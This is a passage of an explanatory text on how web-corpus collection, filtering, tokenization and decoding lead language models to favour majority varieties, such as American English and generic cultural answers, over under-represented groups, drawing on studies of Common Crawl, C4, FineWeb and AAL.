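A model outputs probabilities, and a separate step called decoding picks a token. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its drawbacks as repetitive, generic text and no diversity. Other methods pick a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

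At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are, so the model writes "color" 75% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the program squares them:

0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9

The odds of 3 to 1 have become 9 to 1. Greedy decoding produces "color" every time. The corpus and the model are the same in all three cases. The table shows how often each kind of user would get the other country's spelling when the prompt doesn't reveal where they are from.

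| Decoding | Output is "color" | Wrong for Americans | Wrong for Britons | Wrong overall, if 75% of users are American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 100% | 25% |

The last column helps explain why developers might want to favour the likeliest form. If users resemble the corpus, this gives the fewest mistakes overall, but all of them affect the minority. It would be a poor choice for a model meant to show how varied people's language or opinions are.

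Once the model has written "color" in a longer answer, that word is part of the context and makes an American writer more likely, so later words tend to be American too. Even at temperature 1, most answers should stick to one variety of English, with the variety changing from one answer to the next.

This arithmetic shows how decoding enlarges a difference in frequency, but not that the output becomes more prejudiced. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) compared decoding methods using existing measures of social bias. Searching for likely text and sampling at random gave similar results on measures that compare demographic groups, but the most predictable methods scored as the least biased on measures that score the text itself. None of the measures took the diversity of the text into account, which may have affected the comparison. A model that gives everyone the same bland answer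 can score well on such measures and still leave out the minority's way of speaking.

### When users differ from the corpus

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the cases it is used on. In covariate shift, the inputs differ but the right answer to any given input stays the same. A model trained mostly on questions about wheat may get many about cassava, but the right answers about cassava are the same in both settings. In posterior drift, the right answer to the same input changes. "What number do I call for an ambulance?" should get 911 in the United States and 999 in Britain. Similarly, the Portuguese word *bicha* is an insult in Brazil but means a queue in Portugal. Tian (2024), in lecture slides on learning from other sources of data, gives a limit on a model's error with a separate term for each kind of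 shift.

The kind of shift can depend on how much information the input contains. If a British user adds "I'm in Leeds", their question is no longer the same input as an American's, and posterior drift becomes covariate shift. A developer can therefore fix some cases by giving the model more context, although the model still needs to have learned what people in Leeds should do.

Importance weighting is the usual remedy for covariate shift. It weights each example by its share of the target population divided by its share of the data. If a group supplies 10% of a corpus but makes up half the users, its texts get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and everyone else's get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted average loss on the corpus then equals the average loss across users, provided the group's texts in the corpus resemble what its users write.

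The *Digest* could have reweighted its ballots this way in 1936, because it had also asked people how they voted in 1932. According to an exercise from the online textbook site Runestone Academy, about 51% of respondents said they had voted Republican in 1932, but only 40% of voters had. Each ballot from a 1932 Republican voter should therefore have counted as 0.78 of a ballot, and each from a Democratic voter as 1.2. Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick made this kind of adjustment in 2017. According to the blog post *The Xbox before its time* (2021), they found that it would have given Roosevelt a majority of the electoral votes, but a very large error would have remained. One likely reason is that the 1932 Roosevelt voters who replied were different from those who did not.

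Weighting can correct a group's share of a sample, but it can't recover what the group's missing members would have said. Methods that predict the missing answers rely on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those in the sample answer as the rest of the population would. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) call this assumption transportability in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*. For a corpus, it would mean that the people in a village who post online write as their neighbours who never post would.

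Weighting also makes estimates less precise. If 100 of a corpus's 1,000 documents come from the smaller group, weighting those by 5 and the rest by 0.56 gives an estimate about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted documents, because it now depends heavily on those 100.

Weighting fails when a group had no chance of being collected. The group's share of the data is zero, so calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and there is no document to apply the weight to. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which requires every kind of case in the target population to have some chance of appearing in the data. Weighting works little better for a group with three documents. Their weight may be enormous, and the model would learn the habits of three writers as if they were those of the whole group. Meng similarly warns that small errors in estimating a tiny chance of inclusion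 can produce huge weights that dominate the others.

When the context reveals the group, a language model's ideal prediction is p_g(y|x) whatever the group's weight in training, so weighting only helps a model that has too little capacity or training to learn every group well. When the context doesn't reveal the group, the weights change the model's default prediction. In the earlier example, giving American and British text equal total weight would lower the probability of "color" after a neutral opening from 75% to 50%. Developers more often choose how much of each source to include, which has a similar effect.

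### A limit on the error in a new domain

With no labelled examples from the target population, developers would still like some guarantee of how badly a model might do there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, such as spam filters. They call the origin of the training data the source domain and the place of use the target domain. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their result is

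target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

Source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the kind of data it learned from, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The divergence, d, measures how much the inputs in the two domains differ in ways that affect the available classifiers. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers of the type in use, between how often the pair disagrees in one domain and how often it disagrees in the other. A difference between the domains that doesn't affect how often any pair disagrees adds nothing to d. Estimating d requires only unlabelled text. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell source texts from target texts, and the worse it does, the smaller the divergence.

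The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier of this type could have on the two domains. It is large when the same inputs have different correct answers in the two domains. In the earlier example of a detector of hateful messages for Brazil and Portugal, certain sentences might be hateful in Brazil and harmless in Portugal. If they make up 3% of Brazilian messages and 2% of Portuguese ones, any detector that sees only the sentence must get them wrong in one country or the other. So λ is at least 2%, however much text the developers collect.

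If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19% plus the sampling term. The true error could be far lower.

The proof requires conditions that language models do not meet. It covers yes-or-no answers, while a language model spreads probability over a whole vocabulary, and Ben-David and colleagues note that other ways of measuring error lead to other forms of the bound. It also requires texts to be drawn independently, but web pages copy and quote one another. The sampling term is also a problem because it depends on the VC dimension of the classifiers, which is the largest number of examples they can label in every possible combination. With a VC dimension of a million, modest for a neural network, and a million unlabelled texts from each domain, the term is more than 20. The bound then gives no information, because an error rate cannot exceed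 1.

The bound still divides up the problem usefully. A developer can measure the source error and roughly estimate the divergence from unlabelled text, but can't find λ that way, because two groups may use the same words at the same rates and still want different answers. To find λ, someone has to ask people in the target population what the right answers are.

Even a small labelled sample from the target domain can help. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on such a sample together with a large one from the source domain, weighting the target error by α and the source error by 1 − α. The best α depends on the divergence between the domains and on the size of each sample. In their tests on sentiment classification, an intermediate α beat both using either sample alone and pooling the two with equal weight on every example.

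## How web text is collected and filtered, and who is left out

Weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who had no chance of entering the data. For web text, that chance depends on whether people write in public, whether a crawler can reach their pages, and how developers filter those pages. Pages rarely include information about who wrote them, so researchers have had to infer whose text is missing.

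### Who writes in public

A small minority of people produces much of the text on the public web. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviewed evidence on the sources developers had relied on most. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors are disproportionately male and urban, and relatively few people have written most of the content. News was another of these sources, and in 2018 racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but only 17% of newsroom staff. OpenWebText, a public imitation of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, consists largely of British and American news, and 1% of its 311,000 domains supply 75% of its documents.

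Smaller websites are also unrepresentative of the public. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page describing their creator. Organisations run about three-quarters of them. Among the individuals, the most common occupational category is arts, design, entertainment, sport and media. Most of the sites whose country the researchers could identify are American or British.

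### What Common Crawl collects

Web text usually reaches language models through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008 and provides the archive for free. Its archive for October 2026 contains 2.16 billion pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive made up over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's Llama. A crawler starts from a list of known addresses and follows the links on each page. It doesn't log in, so the archive lacks private messages and closed groups. It can also easily miss pages that few others link to.

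Common Crawl aims to make each monthly crawl a "representative and diverse sample" of the web, and its *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) repeats that the data should represent "the open web". But even a perfect sample of web pages would contain far more text from some groups of people than from others. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares the languages of Common Crawl's pages with the languages people speak. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, Chinese has 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. English therefore has about 13 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic.

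It is unclear how much of this gap comes from Common Crawl and how much from the web itself. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, which would mean that Common Crawl doesn't over-represent English. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that only 20% of web pages are in English, with 19% in Chinese and 3.8% in Hindi, in which case Common Crawl has twice the web's share of English. W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, partly by estimation, so a site with versions in many languages affects the two figures differently. Common Crawl accepts that English is over-represented, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to crawl.

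### Sites that keep crawlers out

A site's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that asks particular crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore it, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite 2025 research showing that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. The two researchers collected these files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% of the sites asked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, to stay away, and 9.5% asked the same of Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% disallowed GPTBot. Only 4% of shopping sites did.

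The differences among news outlets are much larger. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates for political slant and factual reliability. Of the outlets rated neutral, 58.0% barred GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Of the outlets with high factual reliability, 55.4% barred it, compared with 3.7% of those with low reliability.

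To see whether the mix of available text had changed, the paper used a different measure of a site's politics, based on who shares it. Earlier researchers had matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored each site by how many registered Democrats and Republicans shared it. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% barred GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the sites with an audience lopsided towards either party, which the paper calls "hyperpartisan". The pattern was similar for Common Crawl's crawler, although in 2022 both groups had barred it at about the same low rate. In FineWeb, a popular English corpus filtered from Common Crawl, hyperpartisan sites' share of the text rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025.

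Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused this rise, but a rough calculation suggests that it could have. Suppose all the other text came from balanced sites, sites of both kinds supplied equal amounts, and they began blocking at the rates above. The hyperpartisan share would become

0.277 × 0.928 / (0.277 × 0.928 + 0.723 × 0.815) ≈ 0.304

or 30.4%, close to the actual figure. Partisan sites may also simply have published more. The paper's discussion section reports much larger increases, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right since before 2023, which are hard to square with a rise from 27.7% to 31.0%.

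The word "hyperpartisan" may also mislead, because some of these sites seem, from their vocabulary, to belong to universities and churches, whose audiences lean one way even when their pages aren't about politics. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning sites include "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency. Those most typical of the right-leaning sites include "Jesus" with "God".

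Blocking crawlers does not seem to have made the remaining text less educational. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But blocking may affect some developers more than others. The *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers have licensing agreements with OpenAI and allow its crawlers while blocking others, so a developer who relies on Common Crawl gets less of the mainstream press than one who can pay for it.

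### Sorting pages by language

After collecting the pages, developers run a language detector, which predicts the language of each page and gives a confidence score. They keep the pages that score above a threshold. Google required a score of 0.99 for C4, its 2019 English corpus, while other developers have accepted 0.5 from a different detector.

Language detectors make many mistakes in languages with little text online. A 2022 audit of multilingual web corpora by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues found serious problems, especially in the smallest languages, where the automatic labels were often wrong. Van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (*Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, 2024) hired professional linguists to read samples from four corpora in eleven European languages. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, 164 of 200 paragraphs labelled Maltese (82%) were in another language or consisted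 of web links and code fragments. Across seven other languages the figure was 6.4%.

The number of languages in a corpus can be misleading. According to van Noord and colleagues, the corpus OSCAR listed 152 languages but had only 27 tokens of Kalmyk and 13 of Quechua, a language that millions of people speak. *DCAD-2000* (2025) counts 1,915 languages in FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, but that count doesn't show whether each language has enough text for a model to learn from, or whether the text is actually in that language.

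One cause of these mistakes is the text that detectors learn from. For most of the languages that only the broadest detectors cover, the available examples are religious, mainly Bible translations. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) report in *CommonLID* that GlotLID, one of these detectors, favours religious text when selecting web pages. People who write in such a language about everyday subjects, such as football, are therefore less likely to be included in the corpus than people who quote scripture in it.

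To test language detectors on ordinary web pages, the team had speakers of 109 language varieties label lines of text. None of the eight detectors worked well on every kind of text, and older tests, which use clean prose such as translated Wikipedia articles, had overestimated their accuracy on the web. While preparing the data, the team used a detector to remove stray English, but it mistook so many lines of Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona for English that they had to exempt those languages. The new test may still be too easy because it leaves out writing that every detector misses. Finding pages in rare languages by hand would have taken too long, so the team chose pages that existing detectors had already recognised.

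People who write in English can also lose their pages at this step. Lucy and colleagues scored these writers' websites with four English detectors and removed the lowest-scoring pages. With one detector, pages from eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from northern Europe. Some contained names of local people, places and products, which the detectors misclassified as another language. Others had the same content in English and another language, such as Chinese, and a detector designed for one language per page gives those a low score. Asian pages still scored lowest after the team controlled for topic and length, but a country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

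### Choosing the mix of languages

Developers then decide how much of each language to use, and most make English even more dominant. They seldom publish their proportions, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates them by having open models generate text and identifying its language. For the models it examines, the estimated English share is much higher than in Common Crawl. The method assumes that models generate each language about as often as it appeared in their training data. This is plausible for a pretrained model but only approximate.

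*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) gives a rare account of how developers choose multilingual training data. It describes an open model with a trillion parameters. Multilingual data in about 30 languages makes up 4% of the pretraining corpus, and half of that is in Romance languages such as Spanish and French. The developers checked how each addition affected the model's scores on English and Chinese tests, so the amount of text included in a language depended partly on its effect on those scores. Romance and Germanic text did little damage, but lower-quality text in other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could lower the scores considerably.

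How developers sample documents can also change the mix of languages. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, sampled 30 languages from FineWeb2. It weighted each language by its total amount of text, then drew whole documents. This favoured languages with long documents, because their documents were more likely to be drawn and each one added more text. Measured in bytes, Russian rose from 32.9% of the source to 54.2% of the sample, while Chinese fell from 11.8% to 3.9%. The sample contained 266 times as much Russian as Tamil.

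### Copies and forbidden words

The web is full of copies, such as privacy policies, menus and syndicated news stories. Developers usually keep one copy of each document or paragraph. This reduces the weight of text that many sites repeat and leaves unique pages untouched, so it may help people who publish little. But there is little evidence on who loses text at this step. Lucy and colleagues, for instance, removed duplicate web addresses before measuring.

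Researchers know much more about blocklists. The builders of C4, a corpus of web text, removed any page containing even one word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. In a 2021 audit of C4, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found text from American military websites, a good deal of machine-generated text and some of the tests used to evaluate models. They also found that the blocklist had disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities. C4 has about 365 million documents, and developers still use it. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) includes it among six corpora in an audit of American English.

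*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared C4 with and without the blocklist, counting documents in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. A classifier flagged 447,032 documents as AAL without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The blocklist removed 37% of the flagged documents, compared with about 8% of all documents. A word list cannot distinguish an insult from a friendly use of the same word, or pornography from advice on sexual health. It also misses swear words with asterisks or altered spellings, and Deas and colleagues found many of these still in C4.

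### What a quality filter measures

Many developers also score pages for "quality", usually by how closely they resemble a collection that the developers already trust. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, with a classifier that learned to tell Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit apart from random pages in Common Crawl. The classifier counts words and short phrases, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results to get a total *s*. The page's score is then

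1 / (1 + e^(−s))

which lies between 0 and 1. Phrases that are more common in the trusted collection have positive weights, and phrases typical of the random pages have negative ones. A low score reduced a page's chance of entering GPT-3's corpus.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and tested it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suited the test because the writers are all students doing similar work, and official statistics are available for the schools and their surroundings. Newspapers from larger schools, and from more urban, wealthier and better-educated areas, scored higher on average.

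The effects are modest individually but add up. Doubling local house prices goes with one extra percentage point of quality score, as does a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a school of the same size and type in an entirely rural county where 10% do and homes cost a quarter as much. All these factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so plenty of rural newspapers score well. The sample also leaves out schools with no website, which are probably among the poorest.

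Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

These preferences might be acceptable if the filter picked out good writing by some other standard, but Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that it did. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about advertising scored very high, while essays about travelling in groups, which tend to describe personal experience, scored low. Poetry and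 plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored below fan fiction.

### Whose websites the filters remove

The school study covered one filter and one kind of writing. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, including the four English detectors, on one page from each of their 10.3 million websites. For filters that score pages, they looked at whose pages remained when they kept only the top tenth, and whose were lost when they removed the bottom tenth.

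Scores varied widely with the writer's occupation. GPT-3's filter put 38% of pages by news correspondents in the top tenth and 33% of pages by home inspectors in the bottom tenth. A filter that used only Wikipedia as its trusted collection favoured sopranos, conductors and composers, and put about 20% of pages by wedding planners, dental assistants and women who called themselves "momma" in the bottom tenth. A filter that used pages linked on Reddit favoured game developers and data scientists. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. Occupation affects scores because people write about their work, and the filters mostly measure whether a page's subject resembles those in the trusted collection.

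Other developers use fixed rules on length, repetition and symbols, and require common words such as "the" and "with". One well-known set, from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 47% of the pages from fashion sites and 19% from law firms and similar sites. Many of the removed pages were shop listings that probably relied on pictures. A language model learns little from a list of handbag sizes, so removal rates alone overstate the harm. The filters also do not always favour the powerful, since nearly all of them kept individuals' pages more often than organisations'. This surprised Lucy and colleagues, who had expected professional editing to help organisations.

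### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues made the most detailed study of what happens to one variety of English, African American Language (AAL). They ran their classifier over twelve open corpora and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely label. The table shows some of their results.

| Corpus | Documents flagged as AAL | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
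| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 684,099 (in a sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 10,470 (in a sample) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated most educational. Deas and colleagues treat it as a baseline rather than an attempt to capture everyday language, so they exclude it when they give 0.007% as the lowest share in an ordinary corpus.

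The right share of African American Language (AAL) in training data is hard to determine. Deas and colleagues compare its share with the make-up of the American population, but not all African Americans speak AAL, and those who do often write mainstream English in public. Still, any reasonable target would be far above 0.18%. The number of documents is less alarming than the share, since nearly 800,000 of those flagged in Dolma would be genuine even if only a quarter were.

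Three native speakers of African American Language (AAL) read a sample of texts from C4 that a classifier had flagged as AAL. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts where the classifier was barely confident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those where it was most confident. Many of the false alarms were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier may also miss AAL in longer documents because it learned from tweets.

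Much of the genuine AAL in C4 poorly represents how people talk. About 12% of the flagged documents share a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. The readers thought 51% of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to come from a human, and some came from companies imitating AAL on social media, as in the advertisement line "Ball out by clicking the link below".

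The readers also judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 unsuitable for a language model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are weak evidence because the readers hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.19 for suitability and −0.02 for stereotypes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. A text that is unsuitable to generate can also still be useful for training, since a model has to understand language that it shouldn't produce. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English.

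Finally, the team ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of AAL and mainstream documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave the mainstream English documents better scores. Length may explain part of this difference, since the AAL documents averaged 510 words or tokens and the others 785, and at least some quality filters give longer documents better scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little AAL.

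When Deas and colleagues compared different kinds of AAL, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversation higher than tweets and song lyrics. Everyday speech would therefore survive filtering better than most of the AAL on the web, but few such transcripts are online. They suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. RedPajama-v2 supports this, since only 0.18% of its documents are AAL even with little filtering. Stricter filtering reduces the share further, by about thirtyfold from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu.

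### What filtering achieves

Developers have to filter web text because it contains spam, pornography, hate speech and a lot of boilerplate, and because there is far more of it than they use. Wilson and colleagues mention one public collection of 240 trillion tokens, sixteen times as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1, so developers need some basis for discarding most of it. C4's blocklist has faults, but it reduced the proportion of AAL texts that readers found offensive or stereotyped. Some people whose pages a filter removes would not want a company to train on their writing anyway.

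Filtering can also produce better models. In 2024, Hugging Face reported that models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered subset of its FineWeb corpus, scored higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on any other open web corpus. To build the subset, the company had a language model grade half a million passages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the grades. Only about a tenth of FineWeb passed this filter. A student who wants help with chemistry is probably better off with a model trained on more textbooks and fewer shopping pages.

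But cleaner text does not always help. Van Noord and colleagues trained models on each of their four corpora in five languages. The models trained on OSCAR, one of the two corpora the linguists had rated cleanest, did worst. Even when the amounts of text were equal, quality had no clear effect. These were small models that classify and label text, so the result may not apply to chatbots. But in 2021 Leo Gao found that filtering too aggressively with a GPT-3-style filter also made a text-generating model worse at later tasks.

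The tests used to justify a filter can have the same gaps as the filter. MMLU, a test on which FineWeb-Edu did well, consists largely of academic exam questions. Deas and colleagues expect such tests to contain hardly any AAL, so a developer who chooses filters by their effect on MMLU could remove every AAL document without seeing the score fall. The same problem applies to the developers who chose their Arabic text by its effect on English and Chinese tests. RedPajama-v2 partly addresses this problem by supplying lightly filtered pages together with the results of many filters, so developers can set their own thresholds and check whose pages fall below them.

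## How frequency in the corpus becomes vocabulary, knowledge and stereotype

Text that survives filtering reaches a model through its tokenizer, which developers build before pretraining using frequency counts from a sample of text. A word's frequency therefore affects how a model handles it before the model has learned anything.

### Common words take fewer tokens

Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose, often 100,000 tokens or more.

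Suppose a tiny sample contains "color" 75 times and "colour" 25 times. All 100 words start with "c" followed by "o", so the method creates the token "co". It then creates "col" and "colo", which also occur 100 times each, and then "color", which occurs 75 times. If the vocabulary is now full, "color" takes one token and "colour" takes three ("colo", "u" and "r"). A tokenizer built from a real corpus probably keeps both words whole, but it splits rarer words in the same way.

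Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. In this example it is 1 for the American spelling, 3 for the British one, and (75 × 1 + 25 × 3)/100 = 1.5 for the whole sample. Text with higher fertility costs more to process because companies usually charge by the token. Less of it also fits into the limited number of tokens a model can process at once.

### American English from corpus to output

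In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Mir Tafseer Nayeem and Davood Rafiei traced the difference in frequency between American and British English through every stage of a model's development. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. Most pairs are spelling variants, such as "center" and "centre", and the rest are different words, such as "flashlight" and "torch".

American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora. On average, the American spelling made up 73% of occurrences in Wikipedia, 75% to 77% in four corpora of web pages and mixed text, and 87% in a collection of books. For pairs of different words, the American share was lower, from 61% to 75%. The counts are somewhat noisy because many Americans write "dialogue", which the list treats as British, and some British writers prefer "organize".

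All 21 post-training datasets in the study, which include example answers, conversations and preference judgements, also favoured American forms. Of the 28.9 million matching words in these datasets, 76.17% were American, with the share ranging from 65% to 90% across datasets.

Whether American English is over-represented, as Nayeem and Rafiei describe it, depends on the target population. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so a corpus in proportion to those two populations would be about 83% American. But India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries have inherited British conventions, and counting their English users would make the proportionate American share much lower.

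The pairs were then run through nine tokenizers. GPT-4's tokenizer splits American spellings into 2.73 tokens on average and British ones into 2.86, a gap of about 5%. Where American and British English use different words, the averages are 2.27 for the American words and 2.64 for the British, a gap of 16%. The other tokenizers gave similar results, except that Velvet, an Italian one, had no significant gap for spelling. Length may explain part of the spelling gap, since British spellings often have an extra letter, as in "travelled" and "paediatric".

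A developer can also inherit these gaps from somebody else's tokenizer. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits every form on the list the same way GPT-4's does. According to Nayeem and Rafiei, a 2025 experiment by Pietro Lesci and colleagues showed that giving a word one token instead of several can substantially change its probability, so the choice of tokenizer can affect what a model writes.

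Models also prefer American spellings when the number of tokens is equal. Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", keeping only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. They tested ten models, a pretrained and a post-trained version from each of five families. All ten had a higher loss on the British sentence in every pair. For the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, the average difference was 0.189 per token. In a sentence of six tokens, the British version would then be about a third as likely as the American one:

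e^(−6 × 0.189) ≈ 0.32

This is close to the 3 to 1 odds that a corpus with 75% American text should produce after a neutral opening. The difference in loss was larger after post-training in all five families, by 10% in Ministral and 90% in StableLM. This may be due to the American skew of the post-training data, but post-training also changes a model in many other ways.

In their last test, Nayeem and Rafiei examined what models write. They took 300 questions from web searches and 300 from Reddit, leaving out any that contained a word on their list. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 answered each question in about 50 words, once in "English" and once in "British English". A classifier then labelled each answer as American or British by looking up its short phrases in the American and British sections of Google Books. When checked on news articles, the classifier was right 93% of the time.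 The table gives the percentage of answers it labelled American for six of the models.

| Model | Search questions, "English" | Search questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
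| Falcon3 7B | 74% | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

Asking for British English made a large difference with the bigger models but little with the small ones. The default figures are probably close to the American share of the corpora only by coincidence, because the models always chose the most likely token, which should have made nearly every distinctive spelling American. The classifier has to label an answer American or British even when the answer contains hardly any phrases that differ between the two countries, as is probably true of many 50-word answers. So an answer that it labelled American after a request for British English may contain no American spellings.

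The American preference appears at every stage, so the data plausibly cause it. But Nayeem and Rafiei varied only the prompt, and they note that establishing the cause would require retraining models on rebalanced data or with a different tokenizer.

### Why so many neighbours eat chicken

Frequency also influences which facts a model recalls. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, whose whole pretraining corpus is public and searchable, so that they could trace answers back to the text behind them. They had the model continue sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and similar ones about clothing, for 110 nationalities and other cultures. They generated 300 continuations per culture on each topic.

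For each food or garment in the answers, they searched the corpus for documents that mentioned it close to the name of a culture and were mainly about that culture. They then calculated what share of all the documents mentioning the item linked it to each culture. If one culture's share was much higher than the others', they counted the item as "memorised" for that culture. Biryani passed this test for India, while roast turkey passed it for none of the cultures. People from eight of the cultures also judged which items were typical of their own. Their judgements mostly agreed with the method on clothing, and somewhat less on food.

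By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the 2,370 different foods it named and 26% of the 1,002 garments. But memorised items made up on average only 4% of its answers about food and 1% of those about clothing. Generic items that it gave for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice and jeans, made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. Almost all the generic clothing words were at least 1,000 times as frequent in the corpus as the memorised ones. The sampling settings may also have contributed, because at each step the program chose only among the model's 50 most likely tokens, which rules out some rare answers.

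The model tended to have memorised more items for cultures mentioned in more documents. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The model had memorised no garments for 65 of the 110 cultures. Of the items in its answers about Mexican food, 42% were memorised, compared with none for food from Trinidad. Part of the correlation may come from the method, since items from a culture with few documents have fewer chances to pass the test for memorisation.

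The model also attributed one culture's items to another, such as when it gave a Korean neighbour a kimono. Items from cultures mentioned frequently in the corpus were the most likely to appear in answers about other cultures. Li and colleagues suggest this happens when documents discuss both cultures together, and in a few examples they found shared topics such as Asian fashion. These answers aren't always wrong. For example, the model had memorised biryani for India and also gave it for Pakistan, where people do eat it.

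The generic answers are also often reasonable, since the task was to give probable answers and a neighbour from almost anywhere probably does eat chicken and wear jeans. Li and colleagues consider such answers uninformative rather than wrong. Generic output is a bigger problem when someone asks for a story set in Trinidad and gets one that could be set anywhere. The study covers one family of models, and its links between frequency and answers are correlations, because nobody retrained the model with more documents about Trinidad to see whether its answers changed.

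### When a frequent name is harder to recognise

A higher frequency of a name in the training data does not always help a model recognise it. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested models on names of places, people, dishes and other things from Arab and Western countries. They asked each model to pick out the name in a short text, and used the same names and texts in Arabic and in English.

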